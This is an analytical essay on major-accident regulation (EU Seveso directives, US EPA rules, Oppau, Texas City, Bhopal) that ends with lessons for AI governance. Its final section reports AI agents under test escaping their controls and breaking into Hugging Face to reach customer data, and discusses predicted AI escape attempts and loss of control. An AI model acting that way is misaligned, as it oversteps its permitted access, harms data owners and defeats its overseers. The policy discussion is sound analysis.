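The latest figures are in the European Commission's *On the Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025), which covers 2019 to 2022. In 2022 the directive applied to 11,059 establishments in the 27 member states, about 43 per cent of them upper tier. Power generation and supply accounted for 15 per cent of the establishments and fuel storage for 11 per cent, so many were not chemical works.

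Over the four years, the EU's accident database published 87 events at these sites, of which 62 were major accidents, 24 were near misses and one was classed as "other". If the number of sites stayed at its 2022 level throughout, the rate was:

62 ÷ (11,059 × 4) = 1.4 major accidents per thousand establishment-years

At that rate, an average site would have a major accident about once in 700 years.

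The European Commission's news release, *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025), gives a higher average of just under 22 major accidents a year. That average counts all 87 events, whereas the 62 major accidents alone average 15.5 a year. The mistake makes Europe's record look worse than it was. It also undermines the Commission's claim of progress, because the Commission compares the 22 with an average of "fewer than 30" for 2005 to 2022 and does not explain whether the older figure includes near misses.

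The report's casualty figures are also inconsistent. Its text gives 40 deaths and 155 injuries, but its chart adds up to 24 deaths and 96 injuries.

| Year | Major accidents | Near misses | Deaths in the chart | Injuries in the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 16 | 9 | 2 | 32 |
| 2020 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| 2021 | 24 | 5 | 0 | 21 |
| 2022 | 6 | 3 | 15 | 27 |
| Total | 62 | 24 | 24 | 96 |

The chart shows no deaths in 2021, although an explosion at Leverkusen in Germany killed seven people that July. That omission may explain part of the gap. The news release also describes the accidents as less damaging than before, but the year with the fewest accidents in the chart has the most deaths.

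### Why the count cannot show what the law achieved

The low number for 2022 is probably due in part to late reporting. The Commission notes that reports usually arrive between six months and two years after an accident, and its figures leave out accidents still under investigation. Excluding 2022 raises the average from 15.5 to 18.7 major accidents a year.

The number of reported major accidents also varies widely from year to year. According to the Joint Research Centre's *The EU Seveso Directive*, it doubled from 2009 to 2010, but Europe's plants are very unlikely to have become twice as dangerous in a year. Even with perfect reporting, a true average of 15.5 accidents a year would produce between 8 and 24 in most years by chance alone, so a real fall of a quarter in that average could take many years to detect.

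A longer series would not solve the problem, because Europe began collecting these reports only under the first directive, so there is no comparable count from before the law. Since then the law has expanded to cover more substances, and the EU has gained members and lost Britain, which had 8 per cent of the sites in 2018. Governments did not report the number of lower-tier sites until 2009–2011, so no one can calculate a consistent accident rate for earlier years.

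Changes other than the rules also affected accident counts. Better instruments and automatic shutdown systems would have prevented some accidents whatever the law required, although the law may have persuaded some firms to install them sooner. Moving a dangerous process from Europe to Asia lowers Europe's accident count but may not lower the world's.

Comparing countries is no easier, because their reporting thresholds differ. *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007) points out that an American company must report an accident at a covered process if a single worker needs medical treatment. Under Seveso II, the corresponding threshold was six people in hospital for at least a day. In the early 2000s, the American system received about ten times as many reports from nearly five times as many sites, or about twice as many per site. Because the thresholds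 were so different, this does not mean that American sites were more dangerous.

### Are companies and authorities complying?

Compliance is easier to count than accidents. In 2019–2022, authorities inspected 65 per cent of upper-tier sites at least once a year, down from 69 per cent in the previous four years. Less frequent inspections did not necessarily breach the rules, since authorities may set a different timetable. Authorities inspected 86 per cent of lower-tier sites at least every three years, up from 65 per cent.

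Emergency planning was weaker. In 2022, 21 per cent of external emergency plans had not been tested within the three years the law allows. Governments mostly blamed the pandemic, though some cited a lack of staff or money. Nine governments used their power to close dangerous sites, closing 67 in all, or 0.6 per cent of all sites. The other eighteen closed none, either because their sites were safer or because their officials were more reluctant to close them.

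These figures come from the governments themselves and mostly describe what officials did rather than what they found. The Netherlands has better data. Kluin and Vollaard (2023), in *Toezicht en pakkans*, present records of 5,975 inspections at 567 Dutch Seveso companies between 2007 and 2021, in which inspectors found 11,079 violations. Violations per inspection fell from 2.88 in 2008 to 1.71 in 2021. Most of this drop probably came from inspectors checking fewer topics on each visit, since violations per topic inspected fell only from 0.36 to 0.33.

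Rob in 't Veld, who studied Dutch regulators' reports from 2010 to 2021 for a doctorate, found that on average 60 per cent of the companies were in violation each year, with no sign of improvement. Leiden University's *No one knows if regulation makes the Netherlands chemical industry safer* (2022) reports In 't Veld's complaint that regulators count inspections, violations and penalties every year and then find the same problems again. The thesis, *Overheidstoezicht op BRZO-bedrijven*, is a case study of five regulators, based on documents and interviews. It concludes that they did enough supervision but that its quality fell short.

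The steady violation rate suggests that inspection has not taught companies to find and correct their own faults. It does not prove that the danger stayed the same, because a violation can be anything from an out-of-date document to a faulty safety valve. These inspectors did record violations, whereas the Indian inspector at Sigachi marked missing safeguards as present.

### Studies of the Seveso directives

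The Commission ordered an opinion survey to find out whether Seveso II was effective. *F-SEVESO Study of the effectiveness of the Seveso II Directive* (Salvi, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2008) drew on 156 questionnaires, 102 of them from industry, and interviews with 23 people. Among the industry respondents, 89 per cent thought the directive made the sites it covered recognisably safer than other sites. Companies bear the directive's costs and might be expected to play down its benefits, but these respondents had volunteered and also had a reason to describe their own plants as safe.

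Only five interviewees commented on whether the directive had changed the overall accident rate. Three thought it had helped and two saw no improvement. One of the two, a Hungarian operator, said the safety measures were already in place before 2004, when Hungary joined the EU. Five industry representatives said companies kept their plants safe mainly because of costs, competition and their public image, although the directive helped.

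Laurent, Pey and colleagues (2021) are more pessimistic in *A critical perspective on the implementation of the EU Council Seveso Directives*. They reviewed official documents and accident databases for France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and concluded that accidents had become neither fewer nor less severe. However, their overview covers only some of the accidents between 1970 and 2018 and does not adjust for the number of plants or the amount produced. It is no better than the Commission's count at isolating the effect of the law, and they concede that the directives' effectiveness is difficult to judge.

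A stronger study would compare regulated sites with similar unregulated ones, as researchers have done for everyday injuries. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 workplaces that California had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that inspectors could have visited but did not. They estimated that an inspection reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent. The same method would not work for major accidents, because at Europe's recent rate, 818 Seveso sites would have about one a year between them, far too few to compare the two groups.

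### What happened at American plants?

The best long-term evidence comes from the United States, where EPA's rule requires each covered plant to submit a five-year accident history. Kleindorfer and colleagues followed 10,446 plants that submitted histories in both 1999–2000 and 2004–2005. The first histories mostly described the years before companies had to comply, so the study is close to a before-and-after comparison.

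The plants reported significantly fewer accidents in the second period, but almost all of the decline was in accidents that injured workers. The number of accidents that caused harm off site, which EPA's rule was mainly supposed to prevent, did not fall. The accidents did not become less severe either.

The fall in worker injuries may not have been entirely real, because companies had probably become stricter about which injuries they counted. But in the second period the plants held more hazardous material relative to the legal thresholds, and industrial output was growing, so accidents might have increased without the rule. The study had no group of unregulated plants to settle the question, and many of these plants had been under OSHA's process safety standard since 1992. EPA paid for part of the research and two of its engineers worked on it, yet the study found that the original estimates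 of the rule's benefits had been very optimistic.

Its most encouraging finding is that the number of plants submitting plans fell by a fifth between the two rounds, from 15,145 to 12,065. Many companies had reduced their stocks below the threshold or switched to safer materials. Some water treatment works, for example, had stopped using chlorine gas. Part of the fall may not reflect real changes, since companies calculated their stocks in different ways and some may have wrongly failed to register. But a works that no longer stores chlorine gas cannot release it, so the fall is the clearest sign that the rule reduced the danger to the public. The study of 10,446 plants could not measure this benefit because it included only plants that stayed in the programme.

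A single accident can also outweigh years of small improvements. In March 2005, explosions at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180, according to the OECD's *Benefits of Regulation for Chemical Accident Prevention, Preparedness and Response* (2025). The Chemical Safety Board found that OSHA and EPA had inspected too little and enforced the rules too weakly.

Accidents are concentrated at a small number of plants. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, counted 530 accidents at 258 chemical plants between 2004 and 2013. The 99 plants with more than one accident accounted for 70 per cent of the total. Chance would produce some repeat accidents, but not 16 plants with six or more each, including one with 18. Some of these may be very large sites with many processes. Even so, the figures are a good reason to send inspectors back to the same plants,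 which would cost other companies nothing.

In July 2013, seventeen years after issuing its main rule, EPA was still working out how to evaluate it. *OSWER Risk Management Program Evaluation Scoping Project* (2013) discusses how the agency could link its records of inspections and penalties with the companies' own plans.

EPA cites a decline in reportable US accidents to support its 2026 proposal to undo much of its 2024 rule, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The Environmental Protection Network objects in its *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) that the data cover 2014 to 2023, before the main provisions of the 2024 rule took effect, and that 335 accidents in those years still had off-site effects. The objection is correct but does not fully answer EPA, because the decline shows that some improvement was possible without the new provisions.

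### Rouen and Leverkusen

Severe accidents still happen at sites covered by the Seveso law, and the Commission mentioned two of them in its anniversary statement. On 26 September 2019 a fire in Rouen, in northern France, burned about 9,500 tonnes of material at the Lubrizol works and the Normandie Logistique warehouses next door. The Lubrizol works was an upper-tier site that made lubricant additives. No one died, but the smoke spread soot over a wide area, and farmers had to stop selling milk and crops. The prefect, the state's local representative, waited about five hours before sounding the public sirens.

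Nearly half of the burned material was in the warehouses, which stored goods for Lubrizol but were not a Seveso site. The directive sets its duties site by site, so a company can keep part of its stock with a neighbour that has far fewer obligations. A French Senate inquiry in 2020 also criticised the level of enforcement. Inspections of industrial sites had fallen from about 30,000 in 2006 to about 18,000 in 2018. The government then tightened the rules for storing flammable liquids, required better records of stocks and set up an independent bureau to investigate industrial accidents.

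The explosion at Leverkusen on 27 July 2021 was a runaway reaction. Currenta, a company that runs services for a large chemical park, was storing liquid chemical waste in a heated tank before burning it. Experts concluded that the company had kept the waste too warm. It began to react with itself, and the pressure rose faster than the tank's safety equipment could release it. The tank burst and its contents caught fire. Seven workers died and 31 people were injured. The authorities quickly told residents to stay indoors.

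The two accidents point to different weaknesses. At Rouen, the law did not fully cover a danger that crossed the boundary between two firms. At Leverkusen, it already required the operator to identify and control the danger, so a better check on how the company decided what temperature was safe would probably have helped more than a new duty. Neither accident proves that the law is useless, because investigators cannot study the accidents it prevented.

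### What compliance costs

Most companies in the 2008 survey did not find the directive very expensive. For the safety report, 62 per cent estimated less than ten person-months of work and 10 per cent more than thirty. The average cost was 20,000 to 50,000 euros. These figures cover mainly the paperwork. Seventy-one per cent had no estimate of the cost of the equipment and other measures they had added as a result of the analysis, and 91 per cent had no estimate of the directive's benefits.

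Industry generally described the costs as marginal and said that companies would have to take most of the measures anyway. No respondent named an unnecessary provision. Respondents did complain about bureaucracy, especially about authorities asking for different things in different countries or even regions. Several said that a skilled inspector reduced the burden, because the company could explain its safety measures to someone who understood them.

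Small companies were less satisfied. One industry association cited an estimate that a safety report could cost about 10 per cent of a company's profit after tax. Small and medium-sized firms sent in only 15 of the 102 industry questionnaires, so the survey probably understates their difficulties.

Respondents were evenly divided on whether safety rules drove production out of Europe. Most thought overall business costs mattered more. One British operator said lower costs and looser requirements were drawing work to eastern member states, while another said its plants in China and India followed western European standards. Salvi and colleagues found no study that had measured the effect.

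The American figures are more detailed. EPA estimates that its 2026 proposal would save 2,257 small businesses an average of $87,400 each over ten years. The OECD quotes EPA's estimate that the whole 2024 rule would cost $257 million a year, compared with $540 million a year in harm from reported accidents between 2016 and 2020. On those figures alone, the rule would have to prevent nearly half of the harm to pay for itself. That is a lot to expect, given the modest changes that Kleindorfer and colleagues found after the original rule.

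But the $540 million leaves out several kinds of harm, including pollution, lost production and the cost of emergency services. Europe has no better figure. In a report on Seveso II, published by EU Monitor, the Commission used a British method that also omits environmental damage and estimated several billion euros a year. Five years of American accidents are also unlikely to include a disaster on the scale of Bhopal, so EPA's comparison leaves out what could be the rule's largest benefit, which is preventing one.

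## Why did major-accident rules come after disasters?

The number of deaths does not explain which accidents led to general laws. Seveso killed no one at the time, yet Europe's law on major hazards is named after it. Explosions at Oppau in Germany in 1921 and at Texas City in the United States in 1947 each killed more than 500 people, but neither led to a law that made operators analyse their major-accident hazards. Both governments made new rules within months, but only for the kind of fertiliser that had exploded.

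### Oppau, 1921

The chemical firm BASF made fertiliser at Oppau, on the Rhine, from equal parts of ammonium nitrate, which can explode, and ammonium sulphate, which cannot. The fertiliser hardened in storage, so workers drilled holes in it and broke it up with small explosive charges. *Oppau 1921* (Hörcher, 2016) reports that when BASF tested this method, only mixtures with more than 55 per cent ammonium nitrate exploded, and that the firm went on to fire about 20,000 blasts without a notable incident.

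In early 1921 BASF changed its drying process and began spraying the hot salt into the silo. The new product was finer, drier and less dense, and later tests showed that each change made it easier to explode. Spraying also left about 100 tonnes of dust, richer in ammonium nitrate, around the edges of the silo. Nearly all the earlier blasts had been in the old material, so they were poor evidence about the new one. BASF had cleared only one other silo of sprayed salt.

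On the morning of 21 September, a blast set off about a tenth of the 4,500 tonnes of salt in silo 110. The official count was 559 dead or missing and 1,977 injured. The regular day shift had been due to start half an hour after the blast.

Haller's *Das Explosionsunglück in der BASF vom 21. September 1921* describes the official response to the Oppau explosion. Twelve weeks after the explosion, Prussia's trade minister banned the use of explosives to loosen fertiliser. The national labour ministry then issued a leaflet that prohibited blasting in fertiliser stores, kept the spraying process out of storerooms and limited intermediate stores to 1,000 tonnes. That limit was more than twice the amount that had exploded. In April 1923 a court dropped the case against BASF's managers because the science of the time had given them reason to think the blasting was safe.

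### Texas City, 1947

Without explosives to break up salt that had set hard, some manufacturers coated the grains to stop them from sticking. The French Ministry of Environment's *Explosion in a nitrogenous fertiliser plant* (2008) links this change to the next disasters, because the fertiliser that exploded at Texas City and at Brest in France in 1947 had a coating that contained a lot of combustible organic material.

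The American government had reopened explosives plants to make fertiliser for occupied Germany, Japan and Korea. Workers coated the ammonium nitrate with a mixture of wax, rosin and petroleum jelly and packed it in paper sacks marked as fertiliser, with no warning that it could explode. About 75,000 tons had passed through Texas City in the previous six months.

On 16 April 1947 a fire broke out in a hold of the *Grandcamp*, a French government ship. The captain closed the hatches and let in steam, a normal way to smother a fire at sea, but the cargo was ammonium nitrate fertiliser, which supplies its own oxygen. The ship exploded about an hour later. Another ship, the *High Flyer*, carrying sulphur and more of the fertiliser, caught fire and exploded during the night. Kintz, Jones and Carpenter (1948), in *Explosions of Ammonium Nitrate Fertilizer on Board the S.S. Grandcamp*, put the deaths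 at about 600. The Coast Guard blamed illicit smoking in the hold, according to Marine Link's *This Day in History* (2019), while a trial judge decided the fertiliser had heated itself until it caught fire.

By August the government had announced rules for ships taking the fertiliser to occupied countries. The Gisborne Herald's *Safety Regulations* (1947) reports that the rules required a continuous fire watch during loading and barred explosives and sulphur from the same ship. The Coast Guard also asked the National Research Council for advice on storing and transporting ammonium nitrate, but that work did not cover other chemicals.

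Victims sued the government and won at trial. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected their claims in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), because the law protected officials' decisions on matters of judgement, including the Coast Guard's failure to regulate the loading. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, arguing that a producer could not defend itself merely by pointing to its industry's usual practice, because otherwise "one free disaster would be permitted as to each new product".

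### Quick rules and slow rules

The narrow rules came much faster than the general ones:

| Accident | Deaths at the time | Rule that followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppau, 1921 | 559, including missing | Prussian ban on blasting fertiliser | 3 months |
| Texas City, 1947 | About 600 | American rules for fertiliser ships | 4 months |
| Seveso, 1976 | None | First European directive | 6 years |
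| Bhopal, 1984 | At least 2,259 | India's major-hazard rules | 5 years |
| Bhopal, 1984 | At least 2,259 | EPA's main accident rule | 11½ years |

Mitchell writes in *Signposts on the road to recovery* that governments usually pass successful disaster laws within weeks or months, while the losses are fresh in people's minds. Only the first two rows of the table fit that pattern. A minister can ban one practice in a sentence, but a general law needs lists of substances, thresholds, trained inspectors and agreement on what an operator has to prove, and few governments could have produced all that in three months.

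Scholars and officials have offered several reasons why the general laws did not come earlier. Each leads to a different expectation about the record:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Information was scattered or secret | Rules follow soon after the facts become public |
| A few firms would pay, while the benefits would be spread thinly across the public | Firms organise against rules and the public seldom organises for them |
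| Experts lacked a political opening | A law passes when a shocking event meets a proposal that is ready |
| No authority had the remit | A law passes once some body becomes responsible |
| Governments put industrial growth first | Rules are lightest for the industries a government most needs |
| People discounted harms they had never seen | Each rule closely fits the last accident |
| States feared losing trade by acting alone | Countries wait for a common rule |

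### Was the danger unknown?

Ignorance explains the Oppau explosion quite well. *A factual clarification and chemical-technical reassessment of the 1921 Oppau explosion disaster* (Kristensen, 2016) quotes the official experts' view that the effect of a substance's physical condition on its explosiveness "was not generally known, even among experts". There had been a warning two months earlier, when 19 people died at Kriewald after someone used explosives on a wagonload of ammonium nitrate. But BASF's own tests had given it reason to think its diluted mixture was different.

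The explosion destroyed more than 1,000 buildings in the town of Oppau. Officials did not need to know exactly how the salt had exploded to ask which other chemical stores might cause similar damage to a town, so ignorance is a poor explanation for what happened afterwards.

The findings also spread poorly. Hermann Kast, the leading government chemist on the case, had mostly finished the final report by 1923, but it appeared only in 1925–26, as a supplement to an explosives journal. In the meantime, a widely read American chemistry journal reported that the investigations had revealed nothing new about the true cause.

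American officials in the 1940s did not know that the fertiliser would explode, but they still had grounds for suspicion. Ammonium nitrate was commonly used in explosives, and the port authority in nearby Houston had banned the cargo. According to Jackson's dissent, the War Production Board had commissioned tests of the fertiliser's fire and explosion hazards, then stopped them partway through against the laboratory's advice. However, the appeals court found no earlier explosion of this fertiliser under normal conditions, according to Cetient's *In Re Texas City Disaster Litigation*.

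Britain offers clearer evidence that publicity alone was not enough to bring about rules. Its chief factory inspector published a warning about major hazards in the report for 1967, but the first regulations requiring operators to notify the authorities of such sites came 15 years later, in 1982.

### Growth, costs and trade

Both the German and American governments badly needed the fertiliser. Germany was short of food and owed reparations after the First World War. Haller argues that the state and BASF had become so closely tied that neither saw an advantage in publishing the findings early and widely. The Oppau works was back at full output by February 1922. The American government had ordered the fertiliser made and controlled how contractors made it, so a strict rule would have interfered with its own relief programme. In both countries the new rules let production continue.

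Governments' emphasis on economic growth does not explain the timing of general laws on major accidents. European governments adopted the Seveso Directive in 1982, after two oil crises, when unemployment was high. They had more reason to protect industry then than during the boom of the 1960s, when they did much less about major hazards.

The argument about costs comes from political scientists such as Mancur Olson and James Q. Wilson. A firm that stands to lose millions will hire lobbyists, while a resident whose small risk of death would fall slightly will probably not go to a meeting. The American response to Bhopal fits this argument, since the disclosure rules came years before the costlier prevention rules. The European record fits less well, because the long delay over the directive came from French worries about nuclear power, and companies later described the cost of the Seveso rules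 as marginal.

An accident does little to change who bears a rule's costs and who benefits, so that division cannot by itself explain why a law failed one year and passed the next. It can help explain what a government leaves out, such as regular funding for America's local emergency committees, which had no strong lobby behind it.

France and West Germany had their own laws before the directive, and Britain was already working on its scheme, so concern about trade did not make countries wait for one another. Concern about competition later encouraged regulation, as part of the case for a single European law.

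### Whose job was it?

No one in the Texas City fertiliser's supply chain had the job of asking what would happen if a whole shipload caught fire beside a town. Private contractors made the fertiliser in plants under the army's control, an oil company took ownership of it, and a broker arranged its sale to a French government agency. It then sat in a warehouse for three weeks before independent dockworkers loaded it. Coast Guard rules classed ammonium nitrate as a dangerous cargo but not as an explosive.

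A lack of responsible authorities would also help explain why general laws came in the 1970s and 1980s rather than the 1920s. The United States set up both EPA and OSHA around 1970. The European Community adopted its first environmental programme in 1973, and Britain's HSE began work in 1975. Mitchell argues that the lessons of Seveso could not have spread so widely if the Community had remained a customs union. The disasters that prompted major-accident rules in the Community and the United States cannot have led to the programme or the two American agencies, which already existed.

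But an authority with the power to act may use it narrowly. The German labour ministry already had an office that supervised explosives factories in 1921, but it issued detailed instructions on fertiliser and nothing broader. EPA and OSHA existed for about 14 years before Bhopal without issuing a general standard on process safety. A general law seems to require a responsible authority, but something else has to prompt that authority to act.

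### Harms that no one had seen

Many rules closely fit the last accident. Germany banned blasting in fertiliser after Oppau, and the United States banned sulphur from fertiliser ships after Texas City because the *High Flyer* had been carrying it. Such narrow rules can miss other hazards. Germany's ban removed one way to set off ammonium nitrate, but the wax coatings later used to keep the grains loose helped to create another. If a law had required manufacturers to analyse every process change, they might have identified the dangers of both the spray-drying at Oppau and the wax at Texas City.

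*Reducing the impact of industrial disaster surprises* observes that doing nothing has often suited governments used to short-term decisions. One would expect this if officials discount distant harms. An official who imposes a cost today will probably have left office before the accident it might prevent.

Seveso fits this pattern less well, because the harms people feared most, cancer and birth defects, had not appeared when the alarm was at its height. Dioxin already had a terrible reputation from the herbicides used in Vietnam. According to the United Nations University account, the release became a disaster, by definition, once people learned that dioxin had contaminated them. In the mid-1990s, researchers could still describe it as a disaster without identifiable disastrous consequences for health.

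So people do sometimes respond strongly to a harm they have not seen. A better version of the theory might be that people discount harms they cannot picture, and that an accident in a named town helps them picture one. But this version is hard to test, because almost any hazard that frightened people can be described afterwards as easy to picture.

### Focusing events and ready plans

The political scientist John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), divided policymaking into three largely independent streams: officials notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and the political mood and the people in power change. A major new policy becomes likely when the three come together, during what Kingdon called a policy window. Specialists often have a proposal ready long before then and wait for a problem to attach it to.

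In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied the events that can open such a window, which he called focusing events. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and the public and officials learn of it at almost the same time. It causes harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm, to a particular place or group. Seveso caused no deaths, but it qualifies because it revealed the possibility of greater harm.

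This account fits the death tolls better than any of the others. Oppau and Texas City were focusing events, but there is no sign that anyone had a general law on chemical hazards ready to propose. By the time of the Seveso accident in July 1976, Britain's expert committee was about to publish its strategy and France's new law was close to passing. The European Parliament then pressed the Commission to act.

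The Bhopal gas leak in late 1984 killed many more people than the gas depot explosions in Mexico City two weeks earlier. The Bhopal plant also had an American parent company and a sister plant in West Virginia, and Congress already had a bill to which it could add disclosure rules. The Mexico City explosions had no such connections, and their clearest trace in the laws discussed here is a mention in the preamble to a European directive 12 years later. Because Bhopal had both a higher death toll and more of these connections, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the legal response.

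A focusing event can affect policy long after the public has lost interest, provided that someone turns the interest into a legal duty while it lasts. The slow pace of the general laws therefore does not necessarily contradict the theory, even though policy windows close quickly. Mitchell counted 163 articles about Bhopal in major American newspapers in 1988, but only four between January 1993 and February 1994. EPA still issued its main accident rule two years later because Congress had ordered it to in 1990.

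A more serious weakness is circularity, because a researcher can easily look back at any law and find the window through which it passed. The theory makes a real prediction only if the researcher can show, from documents written before the accident, that a proposal was ready.

### Did disasters create the rules or speed them up?

In Britain, official concern about major hazards appears in the factory inspectors' annual reports and the Robens report of 1972. When the chemical plant at Flixborough exploded in June 1974, Parliament was already considering the bill that became the Health and Safety at Work Act, but seven years of official concern had not produced a scheme for major hazards. An expert committee published one within 27 months of the explosion.

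Flixborough therefore seems to have prompted a programme to address an existing worry. Seveso came too late to do the same, at least in Britain. France had prepared its 1976 law before the Seveso release, and West Germany based its 1980 ordinance on a 1974 act. National governments would probably have carried out these plans even without Seveso.

Seveso's contribution was mainly at European level. It gave the Parliament a reason to press for legislation and made it easier to argue that a major accident could harm people slowly and damage the land. Without Seveso, the Community would probably still have adopted a directive, because national laws were already diverging. That directive might have covered less and come some years later, though how many years is guesswork.

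India is closer to the popular idea that a disaster creates the law. There is no sign that its government was preparing general rules on major accidents before December 1984. Bhopal created the demand for them, and much of their text came from the European directive of 1982. The American case falls in between. Bhopal led Congress to take up accident prevention, but Congress attached the measures to bills it was considering for other reasons.

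### The accidents that never happened

Every case so far starts from a famous accident, which biases the inquiry because such cases cannot show how often prevention came first. When a government or firm controls a hazard early, there may be no disaster to draw a historian's attention. If officials everywhere had always taken advice like Albert Morel's about the chlorine at Villeurbanne, the only record would be a few refused permits in local archives.

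Europe listed methyl isocyanate (MIC) two years before Bhopal, a small example of officials legislating on a hazard without waiting for a mass-casualty event. No one can say whether the listing prevented an accident in Europe.

Nuclear power is a larger exception, because its rules came before any accident at a power reactor had harmed the public. From 1954 American law required a licence for every civilian reactor, and regulators soon required applicants to analyse possible accidents before building. The exception is not a pure one, since the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown everyone what radiation could do. But it shows that a government can require this kind of analysis from the start of an industry, especially one it created.

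A second bias comes from how common industrial accidents are. Between 1966 and 1976 western Europe had at least five well-known ones, at Feyzin, Flixborough, Beek, Manfredonia and Seveso. Suppose that such accidents happen at random at that rate and have no influence on lawmaking at all. The chance that a law passed on an arbitrary date would follow at least one accident within the previous five years is:

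1 − e^(−5 × 5/11) = about 90 per cent

Nearly every law would seem to be a response to a disaster, and ministers would have a recent one to cite in the preamble, so the fact that rules followed disasters is weak evidence that disasters caused them. The British record is stronger evidence because it shows what officials were doing before Flixborough and how their work changed afterwards.

### What evidence would separate the explanations?

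A better study would start from hazards instead of accidents. Researchers could choose a date, such as 1960, and list the substances and processes that specialists had by then described in print as capable of causing a catastrophe. They could then record when each country first controlled each one and whether it had already caused serious harm. If most controls came before any serious harm, the apparent pattern of rules following disasters would largely reflect which cases people remember. The list would have to include hazards that proved harmless, since omitting them would reintroduce the same bias.

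A researcher could isolate the effect of a disaster by comparing many pairs of similar accidents in which chance produced very different death tolls. The wind, the hour and the day of the week often decide how many people an accident kills, and they have nothing to do with how dangerous the plant was. The 1985 release at Institute, West Virginia, killed no one, but it might have been much worse in other weather. If governments legislated equally often after the more and less deadly accidents, then what they had learned about the hazard would matter more than the shock of the deaths.

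Comparing a law with drafts written before an accident can show whether the accident created the rule or only hurried it. If the clauses match, the accident mostly affected when the law was passed. New clauses that address what went wrong suggest the accident played a larger role. Comparing countries that had the same news but different institutions would test whether the institutions' remits mattered, and the order in which those countries legislated would test whether fear of losing trade mattered.

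The argument about costs is harder to test because lobbying often takes place before a government publishes its first draft. A quiet negotiation may mean that industry accepted the rules or that it had already weakened them. Only the private files of companies, trade associations and ministries could show which.

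## What does this history imply for AI hazards that have not yet caused a disaster?

Specialists described the dangers of large chemical plants in print before most governments made general rules about them. Researchers and company leaders have similarly described ways an artificial intelligence (AI) system could kill large numbers of people, but no such disaster has happened.

The strength of the evidence varies considerably between hazards. AI systems could help criminals or hostile states carry out cyberattacks on hospitals, banks or power grids. A system could also act against its developers' wishes in a way they cannot stop, which specialists call loss of control. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. In July 2026, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), agents that the American company OpenAI was testing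 got past their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they reached some customer data.

### Must governments wait for a catastrophe?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, often repeats a remark that the head of an AI company made in private. Gardels quotes the fullest version in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*. The executive expects no effective government action until there is a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", and regards such a disaster as the best case because he or she believes a larger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe would follow without it. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports a shorter version that Russell had given earlier in New Delhi.

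The remark shows how seriously at least one executive takes the danger, but it is poor evidence about what governments will do. It is second-hand, and Russell does not name the executive. An executive who believes rules are impossible before a disaster also has a convenient reason not to push for them.

Russell himself thinks governments should act now. In February 2026 he called it "a total dereliction of duty" to let companies gamble with everyone's lives (Fortune, 2026). In Singapore he added an argument aimed at investors. After a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, he said, the public would demand that the companies shut AI down, and trillions of dollars of investment would be lost (Computer Weekly, *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*). Chernobyl gives this some support, since Italy gave up nuclear power after a referendum the following year. The chemical industry's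 experience doesn't support it, since no country gave up making chemicals after Bhopal, and the works at Oppau was back at full output within five months of the explosion there.

Others also want rules before a disaster. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about the AI company Google DeepMind, says of regulation "the sooner, the better" in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026). *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's systems, thinks such a disaster is on its way. Politicians who believe in the danger may have a stronger motive to act early than politicians had with chemical plants, because few ministers lived near one, whereas an AI system that no one could stop would threaten them too.

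Nuclear power is the usual precedent for early rules, but its history before the first reactor licences is less encouraging. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them examines the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to prevent a nuclear catastrophe before anyone had built a bomb, and finds that they had limited or ambiguous success at best. Governments did not seriously discuss handing the technology to an international body until the bomb existed, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

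### Could a disaster teach the wrong lesson?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI much more capable than people would probably kill everyone. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the book's website, they advise against waiting for a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that alerts governments to a larger danger.

They expect the early signs to be ambiguous. The first escape attempts by AI systems will be rare, clumsy and confined to laboratories, where people can explain them away. By the time a later system tries harder, the public will think it has heard the story before. In their view, a clear disaster would have to come from a fairly weak system, because a much stronger one would give people no chance to respond. The public might then learn the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon,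 for example, companies could argue that they must quickly build more powerful AI to defend against the next attack.

The narrow fertiliser rules that followed the Oppau explosion support this part of the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares also think a warning helps only if people in government already have a plan, which resembles John Kingdon's account of how policies pass.

Their main example is weaker. They point out that governments did not ban the riskiest virus research after the COVID pandemic, even though a laboratory leak was a possible cause. But no one has shown that a laboratory caused the pandemic, so it was never a clear warning about laboratories. They also wrote in 2025 that people had met the existing signs of danger from AI with "a collective shrug", but the Hugging Face break-in led to an investigation and a lawsuit by California's attorney general within about four months.

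### The case against acting too soon

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released an AI model called Fable. Three days later the US government classed it as a dangerous munition and used export controls to bar foreign nationals from it. Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners, so it shut off access for everyone. *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argues that such orders do not help because the problem is the growing ability of AI systems in general, not any one model. It argues that a real solution would need collective action, which it considers impossible at present.

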